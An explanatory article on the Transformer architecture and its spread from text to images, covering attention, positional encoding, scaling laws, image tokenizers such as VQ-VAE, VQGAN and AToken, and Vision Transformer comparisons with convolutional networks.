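# Transformers as one architecture for text, images, speech and robot control

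## What is a Transformer, and what did each field use before it?

A Transformer is a type of neural network that takes a list of vectors and, in each layer, updates every vector with information from the others. A team at Google introduced it in 2017 for translating between languages. It soon became the standard design for language models, and from about 2020 it spread to images, speech and robot control, fields that had until then built their own kinds of network. One design can serve all these kinds of data, called modalities, because software first converts the picture, recording or movement into a sequence of tokens, the units that a Transformer processes. After that step, the network is much the same for each modality.

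### Before 2017

Every neural network is a chain of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Training on examples sets the multipliers, which are called weights or parameters. Designs differ in which numbers they multiply by which weights.

Around 2016, the usual choice for images was the convolutional network. It slides filters across the image, each a small grid of weights, perhaps three by three. At each position, the network multiplies nine pixels by the filter's nine weights and adds up the results. Because the weights stay the same, a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge anywhere else. In a fully connected layer, each unit has its own weight for every pixel, so a grey image 224 pixels on a side requires 50,176 weights per unit instead of nine. The smaller number of weights depends on assuming that nearby pixels are related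 and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

Text and speech went to recurrent networks, which work through a sequence one step at a time. At step $t$ the network combines the new input $x_t$ with a running summary $h_{t-1}$ of everything so far:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A recurrent network applies the same function $f$ at every step, so the design assumes that time runs in order and that the rules stay the same. When Google rebuilt its translation service in 2016, it used eight recurrent layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation. The weak point is the summary passed between steps, which has a fixed size however long the sentence is. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) lists three problems with recurrent networks: details from distant positions get lost, the training signal fades as it travels back through the steps, and step 500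 cannot begin until step 499 has finished, which wastes hardware built to do many calculations at once.

Robot control used policy networks, which map sensor readings to motor commands. A typical one passed a camera image through a few convolutional layers, combined the result with the robot's joint angles, and passed both through fully connected layers that produced one output per motor. Engineers usually trained such a network for one robot and a narrow set of tasks. A network built for a seven-jointed arm had the wrong number of outputs for a robot with more or fewer motors.

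The assumptions in these designs are inductive biases, which are assumptions about the data that a designer builds into a network before it processes any. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines the term more broadly, as anything that leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data. It classifies convolution as biased towards locality, recurrence as biased towards sequential order, and the fully connected layer as having hardly any bias. A good bias reduces the number of examples a network needs, but a network with a bad bias cannot learn the right answer. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) describes these biases as "training data in disguise" and adds that their advantage may shrink on very large datasets. If so, a network with weaker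 assumptions should perform worse when data are scarce and catch up when they are plentiful.

### The Transformer, step by step

By 2017, researchers had already added attention to recurrent translation systems. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept the attention and removed the recurrence.

The original Transformer starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into words and word fragments from a fixed list of about 37,000 entries for English and German. Each entry, or token, has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the network. In the base model, an embedding holds 512 numbers, all learned in training.

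To each embedding the network adds a second vector of the same length, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues filled it with sines and cosines of different wavelengths:

$$PE_{(pos,2i)} = \sin\left(pos/10000^{2i/512}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,2i+1)} = \cos\left(pos/10000^{2i/512}\right)$$

Here $pos$ is the position and $i$ indexes a pair of entries in the vector. Short waves distinguish neighbouring positions and long waves distinguish distant ones, like the minute and hour hands of a clock. Translation quality was nearly identical when the network learned its position vectors instead of using this formula.

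Then comes self-attention, the operation by which each token gathers information from the others, weighted by learned relevance. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind a position has to offer, and the value is the content that gets passed along. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

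$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, computed by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding the results. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for that token, which gives each token positive attention weights that sum to one. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps them from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, large scores push the softmax into a range where training hardly changes the attention weights.

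For example, take the sentence "dogs chase cats", without position vectors for now. Suppose the learned matrices give "chase" the query (2, 1) and the three tokens the keys and values below.

| Token | Key | Value | Score with "chase" | Score ÷ √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.58 |
| chase | (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
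| cats | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.28 |

The exponentials sum to 7.14, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The new vector for "chase" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.58 × (10, 0) + 0.14 × (5, 5) + 0.28 × (0, 10), or about (6.5, 3.5). It is now mostly "dogs", with some "cats" mixed in. The network computes the new vectors for the other two tokens in parallel, since no token's new vector depends on another's.

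The base model runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and vectors of length 64, and joins the results. A single large head scored 0.9 points worse on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and shrinks it back to 512. After each of these two steps, the model adds the step's input to its output and rescales the sum, which helps deep stacks to train. The two steps together make one layer. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. Most later language models keep only the writing half.

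The larger Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, over two points above the best earlier system, after training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The paper estimates that this training took about an eighth of the computation used to train Google's best recurrent ensemble.

### Why order has to be added

Reversing the sentence to "cats chase dogs", still without position vectors, gives (6.5, 3.5) again. The query for "chase" is the same, and so are the three keys and values except for their order, which doesn't affect the sum. The resulting vector therefore can't be used to tell who is chasing whom.

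*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that if a Transformer has no positional signal, shuffling its input only shuffles its output in the same way, however many layers it has. Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance. In effect, the input is an unordered collection, so the network processes an image as a "bag of pixels", as *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) puts it.

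Position vectors fix this. Ignoring its other effects, suppose the vector for first place, multiplied by the key matrix, adds (0.5, 0) to the first word's key. In "dogs chase cats", the key for "dogs" becomes (1.5, 0), its score rises to 3, and its weight rises to 0.73. In "cats chase dogs", the extra amount goes to "cats" instead and the weight on "dogs" is only 0.45, so the two sentences now give different results.

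The same design works for many kinds of data because the attention formula doesn't assume that tokens are words or that they lie in a line. A Transformer can process anything that software can cut into pieces, as long as each piece becomes a vector of the right length and its position in a sentence, on a grid or in time is also supplied as numbers. By 2018, Battaglia and colleagues had described a sentence and an image cut into patches as the same kind of object, a set of nodes with a link between every pair.

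A convolutional network that has learned to detect an edge in one place can detect it everywhere. A Transformer is more flexible, but *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* points out that with a separate position vector for each place, it has to learn the same pattern again at every position, which takes more data.

### Training on the next token

Most large Transformers train on next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every entry in its list, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Text needs no human labels for this, because the text itself contains the answers. (Some systems for images and movements train differently, for instance by flow matching, which turns random noise into data.)

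A causal mask stops the network from copying the answer by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's weight zero. The network can then make a prediction at every position of a training text in one pass. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) shows that masked attention is not permutation equivariant, so the mask provides some information about order even without position vectors. In the toy example, "chase" would draw on "dogs" and itself in one sentence and on "cats" and itself in the other.

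The standard measure of success is the loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a network gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 would be perfect. Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the data, so Vaswani and colleagues, who report 4.92 per word fragment, warn against comparing it with figures per word. Comparisons between text tokens and image tokens need even more caution.

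Perplexity is still in use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a common measure for the models of competing companies. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns from a very large general collection of data. Fine-tuning then trains the same network further on a smaller, more specific collection, and today's language models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

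### Scaling laws

Loss falls regularly as networks grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, loss is proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. On that curve, halving the loss would take a network about 9,000 times larger. The network's proportions, such as its ratio of depth to width, made little difference. These curves are fitted to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one setting to another.

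Anyone with a fixed budget must choose between a larger network and more training data. The arithmetic is simple. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for $D$ tokens the total computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

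(Mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only some of their parameters, need a smaller $N$ here.)

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra budget should go into size: with ten times the computation, a network 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and disagreed. They traced part of the gap to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, which engineers lower gradually over a run. The 2020 study had used one timetable for all its models, and a run read off before its learning rate has come down looks worse than a run planned to be short. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the timetable to the length of each run and fitted the losses with

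$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the unpredictability of text itself, the second term is the penalty for a finite network and the third the penalty for finite data. Substitute $D = C/6N$, set the derivative to zero, and the best split satisfies $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal, so $N$ and $D$ should grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays almost constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and puts the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of $10^{24}$ operations then buys a network of roughly 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens of training.

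Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. This compares only one pair of large models. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt at replication, others have since also found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, but the best ratio between them shifts with the quality of the data. Many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. These results are all for text, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off in other modalities but did not test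 it.

### The cost of long sequences

Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of scores. Vaswani and colleagues accepted this because sentences are short. For a sequence of $n$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, a self-attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$, so self-attention takes fewer operations when $n$ is smaller than $d$.

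The number of pairwise scores grows with the square of the sequence length, but the scores account for most of the computation only in long sequences. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that they take as much computation as the rest of the network when the sequence is about twelve times as long as the vectors are wide, or some 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. Below that length, total computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, since each one passes through every layer.

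Sentences stay far below that point, but other data do not. With one token per pixel, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 50,176 tokens, and every attention head in every layer would have to compute 2.5 billion scores. Vaswani and colleagues ended their paper with plans to extend the Transformer to images, audio and video, and to investigate restricting attention to a neighbourhood so that it could handle such large inputs. The Vision Transformer of 2020 more simply made each token a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which reduces the image to 196 tokens and 38,416 scores per head in each layer.

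## How is an image turned into tokens?

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Software can turn this grid into tokens by cutting it into patches, by matching each region to an entry in a learned list, or by running the image through another network that has already been trained. The methods differ in how many tokens they produce, how much detail they keep, and whether they let a Transformer generate images as well as process them.

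### Patches

The Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, divides an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into squares of $P$ by $P$ pixels, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

tokens, so the 196 tokens of a 224-pixel image form 14 rows of 14. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model lines them up as a vector $x_i$, multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$, and adds a position vector $p_i$:

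$$z_i = x_i E + p_i$$

In the base model, $E$ is a 768 × 768 matrix with about 590,000 weights. The model multiplies every patch by this same matrix to produce a continuous token, which is a vector of real numbers rather than an entry from a fixed list.

The model learns a position vector for each of the 196 places. Before training, these vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried vectors that encode the two dimensions of the image, and saw no significant gain. A larger image has more patches than the model has position vectors, so they filled in the missing vectors by interpolating between those of neighbouring places.

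Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of tokens, to 784, and multiplies the number of attention pairs by 16. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, estimated how much computation this requires for a base-sized Vision Transformer. The last column gives the hours one A100 graphics processor needs for a single pass through ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million labelled photographs.

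| Patch side (pixels) | Tokens | Raw numbers per token | Attention pairs | GPU-hours per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 768 | 38,416 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 784 | 192 | 614,656 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 48 | 9.8 million | 9.79 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 12 | 157 million | 80 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 3 | 2.5 billion | 968 |

Training takes only five times as much computation when patches shrink from 16 pixels wide to 8, because attention scores account for little of the total in short sequences. It takes twelve times as much when patches shrink from two pixels wide to one. Wang and colleagues trained their Vision Transformers for 300 passes over the training data, which would take about 108 GPU-hours with 16-pixel patches and 290,000 with single-pixel patches.

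### Down to single pixels

Dividing an image into patches still builds in an assumption about images, because each patch groups 256 neighbouring pixels before the network has learned anything. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Transformer needs that assumption. They gave every pixel its own token, using small images to keep the computation manageable. On CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in 100 classes, a small Vision Transformer classified 83.7% correctly with 2-by-2 patches and 86.4% with single pixels. On ImageNet photographs at much reduced resolution, their largest model's accuracy rose from 75.6% with patches to 76.9% with single pixels.

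Earlier attempts to run Transformers on individual pixels had given disappointing results, which Nguyen and colleagues traced to image size. A sequence limited to 196 tokens can cover only a 14 by 14 pixel image if each pixel is a token, and accuracy is then the worst of any patch size. When they kept the image at 64 by 64 pixels and let the sequence grow, accuracy rose with every reduction in patch size.

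Nguyen and colleagues also scrambled full-size images before cutting them into 16-pixel patches, swapping the same pairs of pixels in every image. With 25,000 swaps, enough to move nearly every pixel, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position vectors from an ordinary Vision Transformer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Most of the spatial assumptions in the standard design therefore seem to come from the patches. The researchers regard patches as a useful shortcut that trades some accuracy for speed.

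Wang and colleagues extended the experiment to full-size images. For the longest sequences, they replaced the Transformer with Adventurer, a model based on Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to sequence length. Adventurer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 82.6% with 16-pixel patches to 83.9% with 8-pixel patches and 84.6% with single pixels, or 50,176 tokens per image. The first halving of patch size accounted for about two thirds of the gain. They tested Transformers only up to 4,096 tokens, using 64-by-64-pixel images, on which accuracy rose from 68.2% to 81.3% as the patches shrank.

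Smaller patches improve results by more than the longer sequence alone can explain. When Wang and colleagues kept the large patches and quadrupled the sequence length by interpolating between tokens, the gain was 0.1 points, compared with 2.9 from using smaller patches. They conclude that large patches lose information. That may be too strong, since a 768-by-768 matrix can preserve all 768 numbers in a patch. But attention compares whole tokens, so it cannot compare one part of a large patch with another.

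By contrast, the older paper *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023) reports that its Vision Transformers improved a little with 6-pixel patches, which required an extremely large amount of computation, and got worse with 4-pixel patches. The benefit of very small patches may therefore depend on how the network is trained. For the same number of tokens, using a larger copy of the photograph can also work better than using smaller patches. A 448-pixel image in 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel image in 8-pixel patches both give 784 tokens, but the larger image scored 0.4 points higher in Wang and colleagues' tests.

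### Vector quantisation

To generate images as it generates text, a Transformer needs a fixed list of discrete tokens to predict from. Raw patches are unsuitable because a 16-by-16 colour patch can take $256^{768}$ different values, far too many to list. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) showed how to learn discrete tokens for images with the VQ-VAE, a system made up of an encoder, a codebook and a decoder.

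The encoder is a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a small grid of vectors. The codebook is a list of $K$ learned vectors, $e_1$ to $e_K$. For each encoder output $z$, the system looks up the nearest entry:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert^2$$

A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the chosen entries. Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the first entry is closest. Only its number, 1, goes into the sequence as the token, and the decoder receives (1, 0).

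The lookup causes a problem in training, which requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If the encoder's output moves from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.91, 0.2), the nearest entry is still (1, 0), so the decoder receives the same vector and rebuilds the same image. The gradient is zero, and the encoder would get no signal about how to improve.

The straight-through method skips the lookup when passing gradients back to the encoder. It calculates the gradient at the decoder's input and applies it unchanged to the encoder's output. If raising the second number in (1, 0) would improve the image, training adjusts the encoder to raise its own second number, 0.2. After enough of these adjustments, a different entry may become the nearest. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective.

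The full loss has three terms. With squared error as the measure of image quality, it is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert \text{sg}[z] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \text{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the image, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term trains the encoder and decoder to reproduce the image. The second moves the chosen codebook entry towards the encoder's output, in the example from (1, 0) towards (0.9, 0.2). The third keeps the encoder's output close to the entry, since otherwise the outputs could keep growing faster than the codebook could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that anything from 0.1 to 2.0 worked about as well. They reduced images of 128 by 128 pixels to 1,024 indices into 512 entries, about 43 times fewer bits, and the results looked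 only slightly blurrier than the originals.

Squared error tends to produce blur because, when the exact texture is uncertain, averaging the possibilities minimizes the expected error. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) replaced it with a perceptual loss, which compares the features a pretrained network computes from the original and rebuilt images. It also added a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real images from rebuilt ones while the decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The paper's tokenizer, VQGAN, could shrink each side of an image by a factor of 16 and still rebuild it convincingly. A Transformer learned to predict the resulting 256 indices one after another, as it would predict words. The rebuilt images deteriorated when the shrinking went past a certain point, which varied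 between datasets.

### How much detail survives

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) used a common setting that turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each an index into a codebook of 8,192 entries. At eight bits per colour value, the original image takes 512 × 512 × 3 × 8 = 6,291,456 bits. Since 8,192 is $2^{13}$, each index needs 13 bits and the whole image needs 13,312, which is 473 times fewer, or 0.05 bits per pixel. Each region of 16 by 16 pixels goes from 6,144 bits to 13.

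Tokenizing damages small, irregular shapes most. *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ran 6,000 images containing text through various tokenizers, then used text-recognition software to check how many of the words it could read in the originals were still readable. The tokenizer of Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta for both text and images, uses the setting above. It left 11.6% of words readable overall, including 31.4% of large words but only 0.6% of small ones. Resizing the images to 512 pixels and back, without tokenizing them, left 96.5% readable. Chameleon's rebuilt faces scored 0.28 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical to face-recognition software.

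Using more tokens helps keep the words in an image readable. LlamaGen's tokenizer left 15.0% of words readable with 1,024 tokens and 52.6% with 4,096. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024) introduced TiTok, which can reduce a 256-by-256-pixel image to 32 tokens. When Wu and colleagues tested TiTok at that image size, less than 0.1% of words remained readable.

The training loss also matters. *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept to 1,024 tokens but added losses for image regions containing text or faces. These losses compare the original and rebuilt regions using features from text-recognition and face-recognition networks. They raised the share of readable words from 30.9% to 53.1%. Quadrupling the codebook from 16,384 entries without the new losses raised it only to 35.5%.

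In a smaller experiment, Yue and colleagues applied the new losses to the decoder alone, and the share rose only from 23.5% to 24.2%. Applying them to the whole tokenizer raised it to 40.6%. A better decoder could not recover the letters because the tokens did not contain enough information about them.

### Features from a pretrained encoder

An autoencoder can also work without the codebook. Its encoder then passes its vectors, called latents, directly to the decoder, and these latents serve as continuous tokens. In the image generators that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

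Latents usually preserve more detail than discrete tokens. In Wu and colleagues' test at 512 pixels, the autoencoder of the image generator FLUX.1-dev left 87.6% of words readable, while the best discrete tokenizer, with 4,096 tokens, left 60.6%. However, that tokenizer did better than SD-XL's older autoencoder, which left 56.9%. *VTBench* (2025) also found continuous autoencoders ahead on fine textures. Latents have more room to store detail. An image stored as four 16-bit numbers at each of 4,096 positions takes up 262,144 bits, about 20 times as many as Chameleon's tokens.

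Autoencoders learn to reproduce images, and nothing in that task requires the latents to separate a dog from the lawn behind it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captions instead. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a single vector. In every training step, the encoders process a batch of photographs with their captions, and multiplying image vector $i$ by caption vector $j$ gives a score $s_{ij}$. For each image, the loss is

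$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

so training raises the score of the correct caption relative to the others in the batch. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 4 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with two others. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which gives the correct caption a probability of 0.94 and a loss of 0.07. CLIP applies the same loss from captions to images. Google's SigLIP, from 2023, drops the comparison across the batch and classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

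A Vision Transformer image encoder produces a vector for every patch, and another network can use these vectors as tokens. The vectors are semantic features, which reflect the content of the picture more than its exact pixels. Two photographs of a dog on a lawn can have similar features even if every blade of grass is different. Because the features omit some of this detail, they do not contain everything a decoder would need to rebuild the picture.

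### Reading images, generating them, or both

Patches suit a network that only has to classify images or answer questions about them, if it has enough data to learn its own features. If it doesn't, CLIP or SigLIP features help, because their encoders have already learned from captions how the parts of a picture relate to words.

To generate images, developers use autoencoder latents or discrete tokens. Latents preserve more detail but need a training method for continuous values, such as flow matching. Discrete tokens can share a vocabulary with words, so a language model can produce both by next-token prediction, but the tokenizer limits image quality. Yue and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter generator once with each of two tokenizers and tested how well it rendered paragraphs of text. Its output matched the requested characters 79.9% of the time with LlamaGen's tokenizer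 and 95.8% with InsightTok.

A single representation for both rebuilding an image and understanding it has to keep the pixels and the meaning. *AToken*, by Lu, Song and colleagues at Apple, attempts this for images, video and 3D objects. It starts from the image encoder of SigLIP 2 and gives every token four coordinates, one for time and three for space. An image occupies a flat plane at a single moment, a video extends through time, and a 3D object occupies the points on its surface. From each token's features, AToken computes 48 numbers for a decoder that rebuilds the input. It also pools the features of all tokens into one vector for matching with text.

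The table compares AToken with specialised systems that do only one of these jobs. rFID measures how much the rebuilt images differ statistically from the originals, and PSNR measures how closely the pixels match.

| Test | AToken | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Images: correct label, chosen by matching to text | 82.2% | 83.4% (SigLIP 2) |
| Images: rFID, lower is better | 0.21 | 0.28 (VA-VAE) |
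| Video: PSNR, higher is better | 36.1 | 36.4 (Wan2.2) |
| Video: correct clip ranked first in a text search | 40.2% | 50.3% (PE-core) |
| 3D objects: PSNR, higher is better | 28.3 | 27.0 (Trellis-SLAT) |

AToken comes close to or beats the specialised systems on everything except video search. It has some advantage in the 3D comparison because it stores 48 numbers at each position, compared with eight for Trellis-SLAT.

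AToken also has a discrete version, which uses finite scalar quantisation to round each number to one of a few levels. *2D Gaussians Meet Visual Tokenizer* (2025) notes that this method needs no extra losses to keep a codebook in use. AToken splits its 48 numbers into eight groups of six and rounds each number to one of four levels, which gives $4^6$ = 4,096 possible tokens per group without a learned codebook. An image patch then takes eight 12-bit tokens, or 96 bits, compared with 13 for Chameleon. The discrete version labels images as accurately as the continuous one, but its rFID is 0.38. The loss is larger for video, where the corresponding error score rises from 3.0 to 22.2.

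Model size seems to matter when combining so many kinds of data. As Lu and colleagues added video and then 3D objects to the training, the image rFID of an 800-million-parameter version improved from 0.26 to 0.21, while that of a 192-million-parameter version worsened by about half. They attribute the larger model's improvement to learning across modalities. But the cause is uncertain, because the later stages also added training steps and used higher resolutions, and the first of them increased the latents from 32 numbers to 48.

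Lu and colleagues then used AToken in place of the usual image encoder in a 7-billion-parameter language model. By their own figures, the model improved on four of seven image benchmarks and got worse on three, including a test of reading text in images, although they write that it did better on all seven. In a separate image generator, AToken's latents scored 1.56 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, against 1.35 for the specialised VA-VAE. They did not build a single model that both reads and generates with AToken, leaving that to future work.

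## Did Transformers beat convolutional networks at vision?

In 2020 the Vision Transformer overtook the best convolutional networks at classifying photographs, but only after pretraining on 303 million labelled images. Within three years, researchers had matched it by training convolutional networks with similar methods and amounts of compute. Transformers still became the usual choice for large vision models, so accuracy alone can't explain the switch.

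### The 2020 experiments

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their networks on three collections of labelled images: ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and Google's private JFT-300M (303 million). They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and compared it with BiT, a family of large ResNets. The ResNet had been the standard convolutional design since about 2015.

After pretraining on ImageNet alone, ViT-Base, with 86 million parameters, classified 77.9% of test images correctly, and ViT-Large, with 307 million, classified only 76.5%. The convolutional BiT networks beat both. With 14 million pretraining images, ViT-Base and ViT-Large reached 84.0% and 85.2%, respectively, and with 303 million they reached 84.2% and 87.1%. By then the Transformers had overtaken BiT. The increase from 14 million to 303 million images helped ViT-Large far more than ViT-Base.

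Those runs used different settings for regularisation (measures against memorising the training data) on different collections. To isolate the effect of the number of training images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M with fixed settings. A Vision Transformer with 32-pixel patches did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

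The table gives the final results. A core-day is one core of Google's TPUv3 chip running for a day.

| Network | Type | Pretraining images | ImageNet accuracy | Core-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge | Transformer | JFT-300M | 88.6% | 2,500 |
| ViT-Large | Transformer | JFT-300M | 87.8% | 680 |
| ViT-Large | Transformer | ImageNet-21k | 85.3% | 230 |
| BiT-L | Convolutional | JFT-300M | 87.5% | 9,900 |
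| Noisy Student | Convolutional | ImageNet, plus JFT-300M without labels | 88.5% | 12,300 |

The best systems are almost equally accurate but differ greatly in computation. The two convolutional systems came from earlier projects with their own training methods, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained seven ResNets. With about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a Vision Transformer reached 84.4% and a ResNet 82.1%. Another Vision Transformer reached 87.1% with 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, while a ResNet needed 3.3 × 10²¹ to reach 87.2%. Averaged over five test sets, the Transformers needed two to four times less computation for the same accuracy.

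The paper summarises its result as "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning that with enough examples a network can learn the local patterns that are built into convolution. The trained networks were consistent with this. They had learned similar position vectors for neighbouring patches, and some attention heads in the early layers drew mainly on nearby patches, much as a convolution does, while others drew on the whole image.

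Hybrids, which put a small ResNet in front of the Transformer, provide a more direct test of whether built-in convolution helps. It helped on a small compute budget, where one hybrid scored 84.9% with about half the computation that a pure Transformer needed for 84.4%. The advantage disappeared at around 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, where a hybrid and a pure Transformer both scored 87.1%.

### Training with less data

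Vision Transformers can do well without the hundreds of millions of training images that the 2020 results seemed to imply they needed. Two months after those results, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained the same network as ViT-Base on ImageNet alone. Their DeiT-B reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the original at the same image size. The main training run took 53 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

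The improvement came from the training method, mainly data augmentation, which alters the training pictures so that the network rarely processes the same one twice. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Without these two, DeiT-B's accuracy at the standard image size of 224 pixels fell from 81.8% to 75.8%. *A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) describes later work by Steiner and colleagues, which found that well-tuned augmentation and regularisation can generally replace about nine tenths of the training images.

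Touvron and colleagues trained a convolutional network, RegNetY, with the same data and augmentation as DeiT-B. It had 84 million parameters, close to DeiT-B's 86 million, and reached 82.9% accuracy. With training on ImageNet alone, convolution still led by 1.1 points, a much smaller gap than in the 2020 figures.

They closed the rest of the gap with distillation, in which a trained network (the teacher) supplies labels for another (the student). Half of the student's loss came from the true label $y$ and half from the teacher's best guess $y_t$:

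$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(p, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(p, y_t)$$

Here $p$ is the student's predicted probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy, the same $-\ln p$ penalty that language models use. A convolutional teacher that scored 80.0% produced a student that scored 82.7%, while a Transformer teacher that scored 81.8% produced a student that scored 81.9%. With the 82.9% RegNetY as the teacher, and with longer training and larger images, the student reached 85.2%, compared with 84.2% for the original ViT-Base after pretraining on JFT-300M.

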